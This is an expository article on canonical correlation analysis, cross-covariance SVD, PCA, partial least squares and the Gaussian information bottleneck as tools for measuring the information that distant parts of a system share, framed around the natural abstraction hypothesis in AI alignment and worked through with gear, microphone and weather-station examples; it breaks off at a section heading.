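# Linear and Gaussian methods for finding the information that distant parts of a system share

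## What it means for distant parts of a system to share information

In a system with many interacting variables, two groups of variables that lie far apart usually share little information, and a few numbers can often capture it. Canonical correlation analysis, the singular value decomposition of a matrix of covariances, and the Gaussian information bottleneck are standard linear methods for finding these numbers. Around 2021, researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, began using such methods to test the conjecture that a short summary of one part of the physical world is usually enough to predict anything far away from it.

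Two small patches of metal on opposite sides of a gear share information about the angle through which the gear has turned, because the metal is rigid and both patches turn together. If each patch contains a hundred atoms, recording their positions takes 300 coordinates per patch. Nearly all the detail in the first patch's coordinates is useless for predicting the second's, because the vibration of any one atom dies out among its neighbours. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, uses a gear in this way in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), where the rotation angle alone stands in for the motion of all the gear's atoms when predicting the rest of the gearbox.

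Which numbers matter depends on what one wants to predict. If there is a thermometer next to the gear, the gear's temperature matters too. In episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI safety research, Wentworth gave six numbers for a water bottle, which describe its position and orientation. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that one also needs to know whether the lid is open. The lid adds at most six more numbers, so the total is still far smaller than the number of particles in the bottle.

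### Covariance and mutual information

A random vector is a list of uncertain quantities treated as one object, such as the 300 coordinates of a patch. We call such a list a block, and we write X for one block and Y for a distant one.

The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,b) = E\big[(a - E[a])(b - E[b])\big]$$

The covariance of height and weight in adults is positive, since tall people tend to be heavier. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

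Variables are jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. For example, two bathroom scales might share a calibration error and each have a separate error as well. If these three errors are Gaussian and independent, the scales' total errors are jointly Gaussian. Unlike variables in general, jointly Gaussian variables have a distribution that is fully determined by their means and covariances, and they are independent if their covariances are zero.

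Mutual information measures dependence of any shape. It is the number of bits by which knowing one block reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum. A fair coin flip and an accurate written record of it share one bit. If the record is wrong a tenth of the time, they share 0.53 bits. Two separate flips of a fair coin share none. For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 1.2 bits at a correlation of 0.9 and less than 0.01 bits at 0.1.

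### Separators and distance

X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning X does not change the prediction for Y. In symbols, $P(x,y \mid z) = P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)$. Rolls of a die of unknown bias are the usual example. After nineteen sixes in twenty rolls, anyone would bet on another six, but someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the next roll from those twenty.

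A Bayes net is a diagram of such relations. Arrows run between variables without forming a loop, and each variable's distribution depends directly only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Wentworth's example in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) is a hot toaster and a distant thermometer. The toaster warms the nearest layer of air, that layer warms the next, and so on until the last layer warms the thermometer.

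Any one of those layers is a separator, meaning a set of variables that makes two blocks independent once its values are known. A separator that surrounds a block is a Markov blanket. For a single variable in a Bayes net, the blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. A closed box has one too, made up of its walls together with the state of its contents at the moments of closing and opening. (Wentworth calls any cut through the network a Markov blanket, whether or not it goes all the way round.)

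"Far away" then means that many separators lie in sequence between X and Y. By the data processing inequality, information cannot increase as it passes through them. Suppose someone copies the faulty record of the coin flip with the same one-in-ten error rate, someone else copies that copy, and so on. The second record shares 0.32 bits with the coin, and the tenth shares 0.008. Wentworth's theorem concerns the limit of many layers, where only perfectly conserved information survives.

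This is a loose notion of distance. Filan pointed out that the nested layers can be packed tightly or loosely, so counting them does not distinguish three units of distance from ten. Shared information also depends on direction. His example was a house with a directional antenna broadcasting *The Simpsons*. A block of air in the beam's path shares a whole episode with the house, while a block the same distance away on another side does not. The definition also assumes that the system has already been divided into local variables. If each variable were instead a mixture of quantities from five remote places, near and far would have no meaning.

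### The exact summary

In an earlier essay, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), Wentworth argued that a good high-level description of X must contain everything relevant to the variables far from X, after averaging over the nearby ones. For example, to predict the sun's path, an astronomer needs another star's total mass and centre of mass, but not the arrangement of matter inside it. To plan the Los Angeles end of a trip from San Francisco, a driver needs to know which highway the middle leg uses and roughly when that leg ends.

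There is an exact version of this. Send each possible value x of the first block to the distribution of Y given that value:

$$S(x) = P(Y \mid X = x)$$

Two values of X get the same summary exactly when they lead to the same prediction for Y. For example, let X be a thousand flips of a coin of unknown bias and Y the next thousand flips of the same coin. Only the number of heads in X matters for predicting Y, so the exact summary is that number, and the $2^{1000}$ possible sequences fall into 1,001 classes.

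The map $S$ preserves all the information that $X$ has about $Y$, so $I(S(X);Y) = I(X;Y)$. It also keeps no more than this requires. If another function $f$ preserves all this information too, the prediction of $Y$ from $f(x)$ must equal the prediction from $x$, which is $S(x)$. Anyone who knows $f(x)$ can therefore work out $S(x)$.

If the variables on the rim of X separate its interior from Y, then S depends only on the rim, which limits the size of S. S can still be far smaller than the rim. In the gear example, S is a single angle, even though a patch of metal has a great many atoms along its edge.

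The essay also considers a stronger requirement, that the summary predict what happens when somebody intervenes on X rather than just observing it. Checking this from covariances requires further assumptions about what causes what.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis builds on this notion of a summary and has three parts. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds the information relevant far away. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds and learning systems arrive at roughly the same abstractions. The hypothesis matters for AI alignment because, if all three claims hold, an AI system will tend to have concepts for the things people care about, and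 people will be able to specify those concepts precisely.

Each claim needs a different kind of experiment. For abstractability, Wentworth proposed simulating a realistic system in low-level detail and checking whether the information at a distance is low-dimensional. For human-compatibility, one checks whether a person would recognise the resulting summaries. For convergence, one trains a predictor in an environment with known abstractions and searches for those abstractions inside the predictor.

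A low-rank measurement finds that a few independent directions account for the covariances between two distant blocks. This is evidence about abstractability, but not, on its own, about the other two claims, because the measurement involves no human concepts and no learner.

Low-rank dependence between two blocks does not guarantee that different agents will converge on related hidden variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents who make identical predictions about two observable blocks but explain them with different hidden variables. It asks when the first agent can be sure that her variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent chose. Her variable must satisfy two conditions: mediation, meaning that the blocks are independent given the variable, and redundancy, meaning that each block alone is enough to determine it. The temperature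 of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks, since each chunk reveals the temperature and their molecular details are otherwise unrelated. The exact summary of X for Y always satisfies mediation, but not always redundancy. For example, two Gaussian blocks that share three dimensions, each with a correlation of 0.1, would easily pass a test for low rank, but Y would not be enough to determine the summary of X.

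Researchers disagree about whether learning systems converge. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (EPFL, 2026) reports that language, vision and video models agree locally (roughly, on which items are close neighbours) but can still differ significantly globally. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker alternative to Wentworth's claim. It suggests that similar pressures produce similar abstractions, much as they led sharks and dolphins to look alike, and that a change of architecture or training may undo the similarity.

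In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues for abstractability without a simulation, writing that something like it has to be true pretty often for science to work the way it does. The speed of a sled on a slope could in principle depend on billions of variables, yet controlling perhaps a dozen makes it repeatable. This seems right up to a point, but sciences develop around the systems that a dozen variables control, and this selection effect makes their success weaker evidence about most systems.

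### Why start with linear systems

A direct test would compute the exact summary inside a realistic simulation, but no efficient general method for doing this is known. Computing the distribution of Y given x requires averaging over all the variables in between. If there are n of them and each can take two values, that means summing over $2^n$ combinations. The work grows only polynomially with the size of the network if at most one path connects any two variables and no variable has many parents.

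For arbitrary networks the problem is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P hard"), which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class of counting problems. A typical problem in the class is to count the settings of n true-or-false switches that make a given logical formula true. A network can represent this problem if n fair coin flips set the switches and further variables evaluate the formula step by step, with Y as the result. The probability that Y is true is then the number of settings that make the formula true, divided by $2^n$. A fast method for computing probabilities in any network would therefore also count these settings fast, and even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

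Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, showed that even estimating the count is intractable for most of the restricted kinds of formula he studied. Running the simulation many times does not solve the problem either. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, an overview from Princeton, notes that some distributions can be sampled quickly but, under standard assumptions, cannot be calculated quickly. These are all worst-case results, and Wentworth said that a typical physical system might be easier. He took these results as a reason to approximate from the start.

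His first approximation was the linear-Gaussian network, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent Gaussian noise. All the variables are then jointly Gaussian, and the exact summary has a closed form:

$$P(Y \mid X = x) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_y + \Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}(x-\mu_x),\;\; \Sigma_{yy} - \Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\Sigma_{xy}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ stands for a Gaussian with the given mean and covariance, and $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the means of the blocks. $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$ are the tables of covariances within each block, and $\Sigma_{xy}$ is the table of covariances between them ($\Sigma_{yx}$ is the same table with rows and columns swapped). The value x appears only in the mean, so the vector $\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}x$ is the whole summary. The number of independent numbers in it is the rank of $\Sigma_{xy}$, which is the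 number of its rows that are linearly independent. Matrix multiplication and inversion have replaced the sum over $2^n$ combinations, and this let Wentworth run his first test on a random network of 50,000 variables.

He expected the approximation to work for any system with smooth dynamics and small noise. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and small noise keeps each variable within such a stretch. He pictured a solid object in a heat bath, whose pieces pull on one another elastically while thermal motion jostles them. The noise also has to stay small as it spreads, which rules out chaotic systems and in practice requires friction in most of the ways the system can move.

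The gear shows what happens at the edge of that range. If it is nearly locked and only jitters about a fixed angle, each atom moves back and forth along a short, almost straight arc, and the matrix of covariances between two patches has approximately rank one. If the gear is instead equally likely to stop at any angle, an atom's horizontal position follows the cosine of the angle and its vertical position follows the sine. The cosine and sine are uncorrelated, so the rank rises to two. A single angle still describes the rotation that the patches share, but a linear method needs both its cosine and its sine to represent it.

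## Cross-covariance and canonical correlation

The rank of $\Sigma_{xy}$ gives the number of quantities that two Gaussian blocks share, but not which quantities these are or how strong each link is. The singular value decomposition (SVD) of $\Sigma_{xy}$ and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) both supply this information. CCA first transforms each block so that its variables are uncorrelated and have variance one, then takes the SVD of the cross-covariance between the transformed blocks. The two methods agree on the number of shared quantities, but they often disagree on how to compute them from X.

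### The SVD of the cross-covariance matrix

Let X have p variables and Y have q, all with mean zero. The SVD factors the p × q matrix of covariances between them:

$$\Sigma_{xy} = U D V^\top = \sum_i d_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are $v_1, v_2, \dots$. The numbers $d_i$, called the singular values, are nonnegative and ordered from largest to smallest. The number of positive singular values is the rank of the matrix.

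Each vector is a set of weights, so $u_1^\top X$ is a weighted sum of the variables in X, and $v_1^\top Y$ is a weighted sum of those in Y. For any weights u and v, the covariance of $u^\top X$ and $v^\top Y$ is $u^\top \Sigma_{xy} v$. Among weight vectors of length one, $u_1$ and $v_1$ give the largest covariance, which is $d_1$. The second pair gives the largest covariance among unit vectors orthogonal to the first pair, and so on. The first pair also gives the closest rank-one approximation to $\Sigma_{xy}$ in squared error, as *A Unified Parallel Algorithm for Regularized Group PLS Scalable to Big Data* (2017) sets out.

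The X sum from one pair has zero covariance with the Y sum from any other pair, so $u_1^\top X$ is uncorrelated with $v_2^\top Y$. But $u_1^\top X$ and $u_2^\top X$ can be strongly correlated, because the SVD of $\Sigma_{xy}$ does not use $\Sigma_{xx}$.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, wanted to compare whole groups of measurements, such as the two components of wind velocity at one place and at another, or people's scores on mental tests and their physical measurements. He looked for the weighted sum of each group that would give the highest correlation between the two:

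$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\; \frac{a^\top \Sigma_{xy}\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_{xx}\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma_{yy}\, b}}$$

Canonical correlation analysis in effect fixes the variance of each weighted sum, whereas the SVD of $\Sigma_{xy}$ fixes the length of each weight vector. Hotelling called the two most correlated sums the first pair of canonical variates and their correlation the first canonical correlation. The second pair has the highest correlation among sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and later pairs are defined the same way, up to the number of variables in the smaller block. Every canonical correlation lies between 0 and 1.

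Whitening turns this into an SVD problem. To whiten a block is to rescale and rotate it so that its variables are uncorrelated and have variance one. Multiplying X by $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}$ does this, since the covariance matrix of the result is $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{xx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2} = I$. In a whitened block, every weight vector of length one gives a sum with variance one, so maximising covariance and maximising correlation are the same problem. The canonical correlations are therefore the singular values of the cross-covariance between the whitened blocks:

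$$K = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{xy}\,\Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2}$$

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Obtain $\Sigma_{xx}$, $\Sigma_{yy}$ and $\Sigma_{xy}$, either from a model or from data (where sampling noise inflates the correlations).
2. Factor $\Sigma_{xx}$ into eigenvectors and eigenvalues, $\Sigma_{xx} = Q \Lambda Q^\top$, and replace each eigenvalue λ by $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. This gives $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2} = Q\Lambda^{-1/2}Q^\top$. Do the same for $\Sigma_{yy}$.
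3. Multiply the three matrices to get K.
4. Take the SVD of K. Its singular values are $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$, with left singular vectors $p_i$ and right singular vectors $w_i$.
5. Convert these vectors into weights on the original variables: $a_i = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2} p_i$ and $b_i = \Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2} w_i$.

The canonical variates $a_i^\top X$ and $b_i^\top Y$ have variance one and are uncorrelated except within each pair, where the correlation is $\rho_i$. Each member of a pair is the best linear predictor of its partner. Huang, Makur and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference*, show that for Gaussian blocks the expected value of $b_i^\top Y$ given $X$ is $\rho_i\, a_i^\top X$. This prediction accounts for a fraction $\rho_i^2$ of the variance of $b_i^\top Y$.

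Stanford's *CCA* lecture notes apply canonical correlation analysis to data from 600 students. One block contains three psychological variables (locus of control, self-concept and motivation), and the other contains scores in reading, writing, maths and science, and the student's sex. The canonical correlations are 0.464, 0.168 and 0.104, so there is one moderate link between the blocks and two weak ones.

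Several matrices whiten X, including $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}$. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, describes three, each of which comes from writing $\Sigma_{xx} = AA^\top$ and multiplying X by $A^{-1}$. They differ by a rotation or reflection, which does not change singular values, so they all give the same canonical correlations. Feucht wrote the explainer because whitening is common in interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work internally. For example, LEACE is a method for erasing a concept such as gender from a network's activations (the numbers that its internal units produce). It whitens the activations first so that removing the directions that covary with the concept's label changes the activations as little as possible.

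### An example in which the two methods differ

Suppose one microphone records a speaker's voice S plus a hum N, and a second microphone, next to the machine that hums, records only the hum. These two recordings make up block X. Block Y is a single distant recording of the voice with its own noise E:

$$X_1 = S + N, \qquad X_2 = N, \qquad Y = S + E$$

If S, N and E are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, then

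$$\Sigma_{xx} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{xy} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{yy} = 2$$

$\Sigma_{xy}$ has one column, so its SVD has a single singular value, which is 1, and the left singular vector is (1, 0). The resulting summary of X is $X_1$ alone. Its correlation with Y is $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 2} = 0.5$, which corresponds to 0.21 bits of mutual information.

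The second microphone gets a weight of zero because its covariance with Y is zero. It is useful all the same, since subtracting it from the first removes the hum and leaves the voice. CCA finds this subtraction. Steps 2 and 3 give

$$\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The only singular value of K is its length, $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. The left singular vector is $(2, -1)/\sqrt5$, and multiplying it by $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}$ gives the weights (1, −1). The canonical variate is therefore $X_1 - X_2 = S$. Its correlation with Y is 0.71, and it carries all 0.50 bits of information that X and Y share.

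### Principal component analysis and partial least squares

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a more familiar way to reduce many variables to a few, but it uses only one block. Its weights are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_{xx}$, and the first component is the weighted sum of X with the largest variance, whatever its relation to Y. With the microphones, that component is about $0.85X_1 + 0.53X_2$. Both recordings contain the hum, so their sum has a large variance, most of it from the hum. The component's correlation with Y is 0.37, which corresponds to 0.11 bits. Reducing X to this component discards the second one, which carries 0.32 bits.

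The same thing happens with realistic data. In *A guide to choosing data compression methods for cosmological inference*, Pyne, Joachimi and colleagues (2026) compressed simulated measurements of how gravity distorts the images of distant galaxies. The aim was to reduce each measurement from 120 numbers to four while keeping its information about four properties of the universe, such as its density of matter. PCA did particularly poorly. CCA, with the cosmological properties as the other block, also did badly when the simulated universes varied widely. When the researchers instead drew them from the narrower range that a first analysis had found plausible, CCA lost almost no information, while PCA did not improve. CCA probably improved because the relationship between the properties and the measurements is nearly linear over a narrow range but not over a wide one.

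Partial least squares (PLS) is a family of methods that use both blocks. The simplest, PLS-SVD, is the SVD of $\Sigma_{xy}$. Canonical PLS, which *Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models* (2025) compares with PLS-SVD, starts from the same first pair of singular vectors but subtracts that pair's contribution from both blocks before finding the next pair.

PLS maximises covariance, which is a product of three factors:

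$$\mathrm{Cov}(u^\top X, v^\top Y) = \mathrm{Corr}(u^\top X, v^\top Y)\cdot \mathrm{SD}(u^\top X)\cdot \mathrm{SD}(v^\top Y)$$

CCA maximises only the correlation between two blocks, and PCA maximises only the variance within one block. PLS maximises the covariance between the two blocks' projections, which is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, so a weakly correlated pair of directions can come first if the variance along them is large enough.

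| Method | Summary of the two microphones | Correlation with Y | Bits about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.85X₁ + 0.53X₂ | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| PLS (SVD of Σxy) | X₁ | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| CCA | X₁ − X₂ | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Analysts often divide each variable by its standard deviation before PLS. This puts all the variables on one scale, but it does not remove the correlations within a block. In the microphone example, the covariance between $X_2$ and Y is still zero, so $X_2$ still gets no weight. Whitening each block both equalizes the scales and removes the correlations within it.

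*Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado, 2024) describes a version of CCA that replaces $\Sigma_{xx}$ by $(1-c)\,\Sigma_{xx} + c\,I$, and does the same for $\Sigma_{yy}$. As c goes from 0 to 1, the method changes continuously from CCA to PLS. Values in between are useful when data are scarce, because whitening magnifies the directions in which a block barely varies, and a small sample estimates these directions poorly.

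In simulations modelled on human gut data, Wells and colleagues found that a sparse form of PLS, which sets many weights to zero, did significantly worse than three regularised forms of CCA. They scored each method by how much correlation it captured and how close it came to the true canonical variates and their weights. These are what CCA is designed to find, so the result is a reason not to substitute PLS for CCA, though PLS can still be used when covariance is what matters.

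### Rank and units

The SVD of $\Sigma_{xy}$ and CCA can choose different weights, but they always find the same number of pairs if $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$ are invertible. Invertibility means that no variable in a block is an exact linear combination of the others; any variable that is can be dropped without losing information. Multiplying a matrix by an invertible matrix does not change its rank, so K and $\Sigma_{xy}$ have equal rank. Hotelling also concluded in 1936 that the rank is the number of canonical correlations above zero, and that this is "the number of independent components common to the two sets".

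The rank of $\Sigma_{xy}$ can be far smaller than the number of variables in either block. *On the Distribution of the Information Density of Gaussian Random Vectors* (Huffmann and Mittelbach, 2021) gives the example of a sequence in which variables i and j have correlation $\rho^{|i-j|}$, so correlation fades with distance. If X is the first p variables and Y is the next q, every entry of $\Sigma_{xy}$ is non-zero. But each entry is the product of a factor that depends only on the row and a factor that depends only on the column, so the rank is one. The only non-zero canonical correlation is $|\rho|$, however long the blocks are.

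The tutorial *Deriving canonical correlation analysis* instead gives the rank as the number of variables in the smaller block, provided neither block has redundant variables. This holds for almost any matrix estimated from a sufficiently large finite sample, because noise fills in the missing directions. It does not always hold for the true covariances. It fails for the fading sequence and for two independent blocks, where the rank is zero.

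The sizes of the singular values depend on the units of measurement. Suppose two weather stations each record pressure and temperature, and that pressure and temperature are uncorrelated. Let the two pressures have a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1,000 pascals, and let the two temperatures have a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The singular values of $\Sigma_{xy}$ are then 300,000 for pressure and 22.5 for temperature, so pressure appears to be by far the stronger link. If the stations report pressure in bars instead, its standard deviation is 0.01 and its singular value drops to 0.00003, which puts temperature first. The canonical correlations are 0.9 and 0.3 in either case.

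Replacing X with AX, where A is an invertible matrix, leaves every canonical correlation unchanged because the weighted sums of the new variables are the same as the weighted sums of the old ones. The Stanford notes check this on the student data. All three canonical correlations stay the same to seven decimal places when every variable is standardised, and also when the psychological variables are replaced by three random mixtures of them. Hotelling proved the stronger result that canonical correlations and functions of them are the only quantities computable from the covariances that are unchanged by every invertible linear transformation within each block.

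This affects any test of whether distant blocks share only a few dimensions. In practice few singular values are exactly zero, so researchers report an effective rank, the number of singular values above a stated cut-off. With a cut-off of 1 on the raw singular values, the two weather stations share two dimensions when pressure is in pascals and one when it is in bars. A cut-off on canonical correlations gives the same count in either unit. But canonical correlations don't measure how much of a block's variance the variates account for. A pair of variates can have a correlation of 0.99 and still account for only a millionth of the variance in X.

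### Which weights give the full summary

Recall that the exact summary of X for Gaussian blocks is $BX$, where $B = \Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}$. Substituting each decomposition into B shows which sums of X it contains:

$$BX = \sum_i d_i\, v_i\,\big(\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}u_i\big)^\top X \;=\; \sum_i \rho_i\,\big(\Sigma_{yy}b_i\big)\, a_i^\top X$$

The right-hand expression depends on X only through the canonical variates $a_i^\top X$ with $\rho_i$ above zero. These variates are the exact summary in convenient coordinates. The middle expression weights X by $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}u_i$ rather than $u_i$. The left singular vectors of $\Sigma_{xy}$ therefore give the right number of summary variables but in general the wrong weights, and multiplying them by $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}$ corrects this. For the microphones, $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}$ turns (1, 0) into (1, −1).

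The uncorrected weights are right if the variables in X are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because $\Sigma_{xx}$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix. They also lose no information if the rank of $\Sigma_{xy}$ equals the number of variables in X, because there is then nothing to discard. Neither condition is likely to hold for a patch of metal, where neighbouring atoms move together and only a few numbers matter far away.

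Wells and colleagues distinguish the weights $a_i$, which are used to calculate a shared quantity, from the loadings $\Sigma_{xx}a_i$, which are the covariances between each variable in X and the canonical variate. The loadings show where in the block the shared quantity is visible. The voice S has loadings (1, 0) because it is audible only in the first microphone, but recovering it takes both recordings. The loadings of the pairs with non-zero correlation span the same space as the left singular vectors of $\Sigma_{xy}$, so the raw singular vectors also contain information about where shared quantities are visible. Loadings are useful for mapping which atoms take part in a gear's rotation, but the most accurate estimate of the gear's angle requires the weights.

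### Mutual information from canonical correlations

If the blocks are jointly Gaussian, the canonical correlations also give the number of bits they share:

$$I(X;Y) = -\tfrac12 \sum_i \log_2\!\big(1-\rho_i^2\big)$$

According to Huffmann and Mittelbach, Gelfand and Yaglom were the first to obtain this formula. The derivation starts by replacing X and Y with their canonical variates, adding further uncorrelated variates if needed so that each change is invertible. An invertible change within a block neither creates nor destroys information, so the mutual information stays the same. All the correlations are now zero except those within pairs. Since everything is jointly Gaussian, zero correlation means independence, and the pairs are independent of one another. The information in independent pairs adds up, so

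$$I(X;Y) = \sum_i I\big(a_i^\top X;\; b_i^\top Y\big)$$

It remains to find the information in one pair. Mutual information equals the entropy of each part minus the entropy of the two together, and a Gaussian vector with covariance matrix Σ has entropy $\tfrac12\log_2\det(2\pi e\,\Sigma)$. Each member of the pair has variance one, and the determinant for the two together is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho_i \\ \rho_i & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1-\rho_i^2$$

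The factors of $2\pi e$ cancel, which leaves the familiar $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho_i^2)$ for two Gaussian variables.

Applying the entropy formula to the original blocks instead gives an equivalent expression, which *Dynamical information synergy in biochemical signaling networks* (2023) uses for signals in cells:

$$I(X;Y) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\det\Sigma_{xx}\,\det\Sigma_{yy}}{\det\Sigma}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the variables in both blocks. For the microphones the three determinants are 1, 2 and 1, so the result is $\tfrac12\log_2 2 = 0.50$ bits, as before. This version needs no SVD, but it gives only the total, not how much each shared quantity contributes.

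Hotelling studied the reciprocal of this ratio of determinants twelve years before Claude Shannon founded information theory. He showed that $\det\Sigma/(\det\Sigma_{xx}\det\Sigma_{yy})$ equals the product of the factors $1-\rho_i^2$, and that it is the share of X's generalised variance (the determinant of its covariance matrix) that remains after the best linear prediction from Y. Each bit of mutual information therefore corresponds to a fourfold reduction in generalised variance.

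The formula makes it possible to judge how much each dimension matters. Take two blocks with canonical correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1:

| Canonical correlation | 1 − ρ² | Bits | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.20 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.5% |

The rank is three, and the total is 1.41 bits. A cut-off of 0.3 gives an effective rank of two and loses almost no information, while a cut-off of 0.6 gives an effective rank of one and loses about a seventh of it. It would take 165 dimensions with a correlation of 0.1 to match the one with 0.9. For weak correlations the number of bits is roughly $0.72\rho^2$, so halving the correlation leaves about a quarter of the information. A correlation of 0.99 gives 2.8 bits and one of 0.999 gives 4.5. If both blocks contain exactly the same continuous quantity, they share infinitely many bits.

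All of this assumes that the blocks are jointly Gaussian. CCA needs only covariances, so it runs on any data, but without that assumption the number of bits it implies can be too high or too low. In the earlier example of a coin flip whose record is wrong a tenth of the time, coding heads as 1 and tails as −1 gives a correlation of 0.8. The formula then yields 0.74 bits, although the flip and the record share only 0.53. The formula can also underestimate by much more. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), which uses the formula as an estimator for astronomical data, includes a case where the correlation, and therefore the estimate, is exactly zero while the true mutual information grows without limit. Finding such information requires correlating nonlinear functions of the two blocks.

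## The Gaussian information bottleneck

Canonical correlation analysis ranks the quantities that two blocks share but does not determine how many to keep. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, penalizes each bit that a summary retains about X. If the blocks are jointly Gaussian, the best summary is a noisy copy of the leading canonical variates, and the size of the penalty determines how many it includes.

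### The trade-off

Suppose a battery-powered sensor measures X and can transmit only a few bits to someone who wants to predict Y. Let T be the message, which may depend on Y only through X. It uses up I(X;T) bits and provides I(T;Y) bits of prediction. The information bottleneck is the problem of finding the rule p(t|x) for generating T from X that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The number β is the most bits one would add to the message to gain one more bit of information about Y. If β is 1 or less, the best message is empty, because the data processing inequality implies that T cannot contain more information about Y than about X. As β grows, T approaches keeping all the information that X contains about Y.

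Whatever the distributions, the optimal rule satisfies

$$p(t\mid x) = \frac{p(t)}{Z(x,\beta)}\, \exp\!\Big(-\beta\, D\big[\,p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid t)\,\big]\Big)$$

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the prediction from t differs from the prediction from x, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The rule depends on x only through p(y|x), which is the exact summary S(x). The bottleneck is therefore a lossy compression of S(x), in which values of X that lead to similar predictions tend to produce the same message. The equation is hard to solve because p(t) and p(y|t) on the right-hand side depend on the unknown rule on the left.

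### The Gaussian solution

Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the problem for jointly Gaussian blocks. The optimal T is a set of weighted sums of X plus independent noise:

$$T = AX + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The noise keeps the mutual information between the input and its compressed representation finite. Fixing the noise variance at one loses no generality, because scaling the weights and the noise by the same factor leaves both information terms unchanged.

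Each row of A is a multiple of a left eigenvector of $\Sigma_{x|y}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}$, where $\Sigma_{x|y} = \Sigma_{xx} - \Sigma_{xy}\Sigma_{yy}^{-1}\Sigma_{yx}$ is the covariance of X that remains once Y is known. These eigenvectors are the canonical weights $a_i$, as substituting them shows:

$$a_i^\top\, \Sigma_{x|y}\,\Sigma_{xx}^{-1} = (1-\rho_i^2)\, a_i^\top$$

The eigenvalue $1-\rho_i^2$ is the fraction of the canonical variate's variance that remains after predicting it from Y. If the canonical variates have variance one, the i-th component of T is

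$$T_i = \alpha_i\, a_i^\top X + \xi_i, \qquad \alpha_i^2 = \frac{\beta\rho_i^2 - 1}{1-\rho_i^2} \;\text{ if } \beta > \frac{1}{\rho_i^2}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

*What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, 2026) writes the weights in this form. Chechik and colleagues scale each eigenvector to length one instead, so their formula has an extra factor for the variance of the weighted sum.

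For the two microphones, the only canonical correlation is 0.71, so $\rho^2 = 0.5$ and T carries no information about the recordings until β reaches 2. For larger β, $T = \sqrt{\beta-2}\,(X_1 - X_2) + \xi$, which is the voice with added noise. At β = 4, T carries 0.79 bits about the recordings and captures 0.29 of the 0.50 bits that they share with Y.

### Why a linear map is optimal

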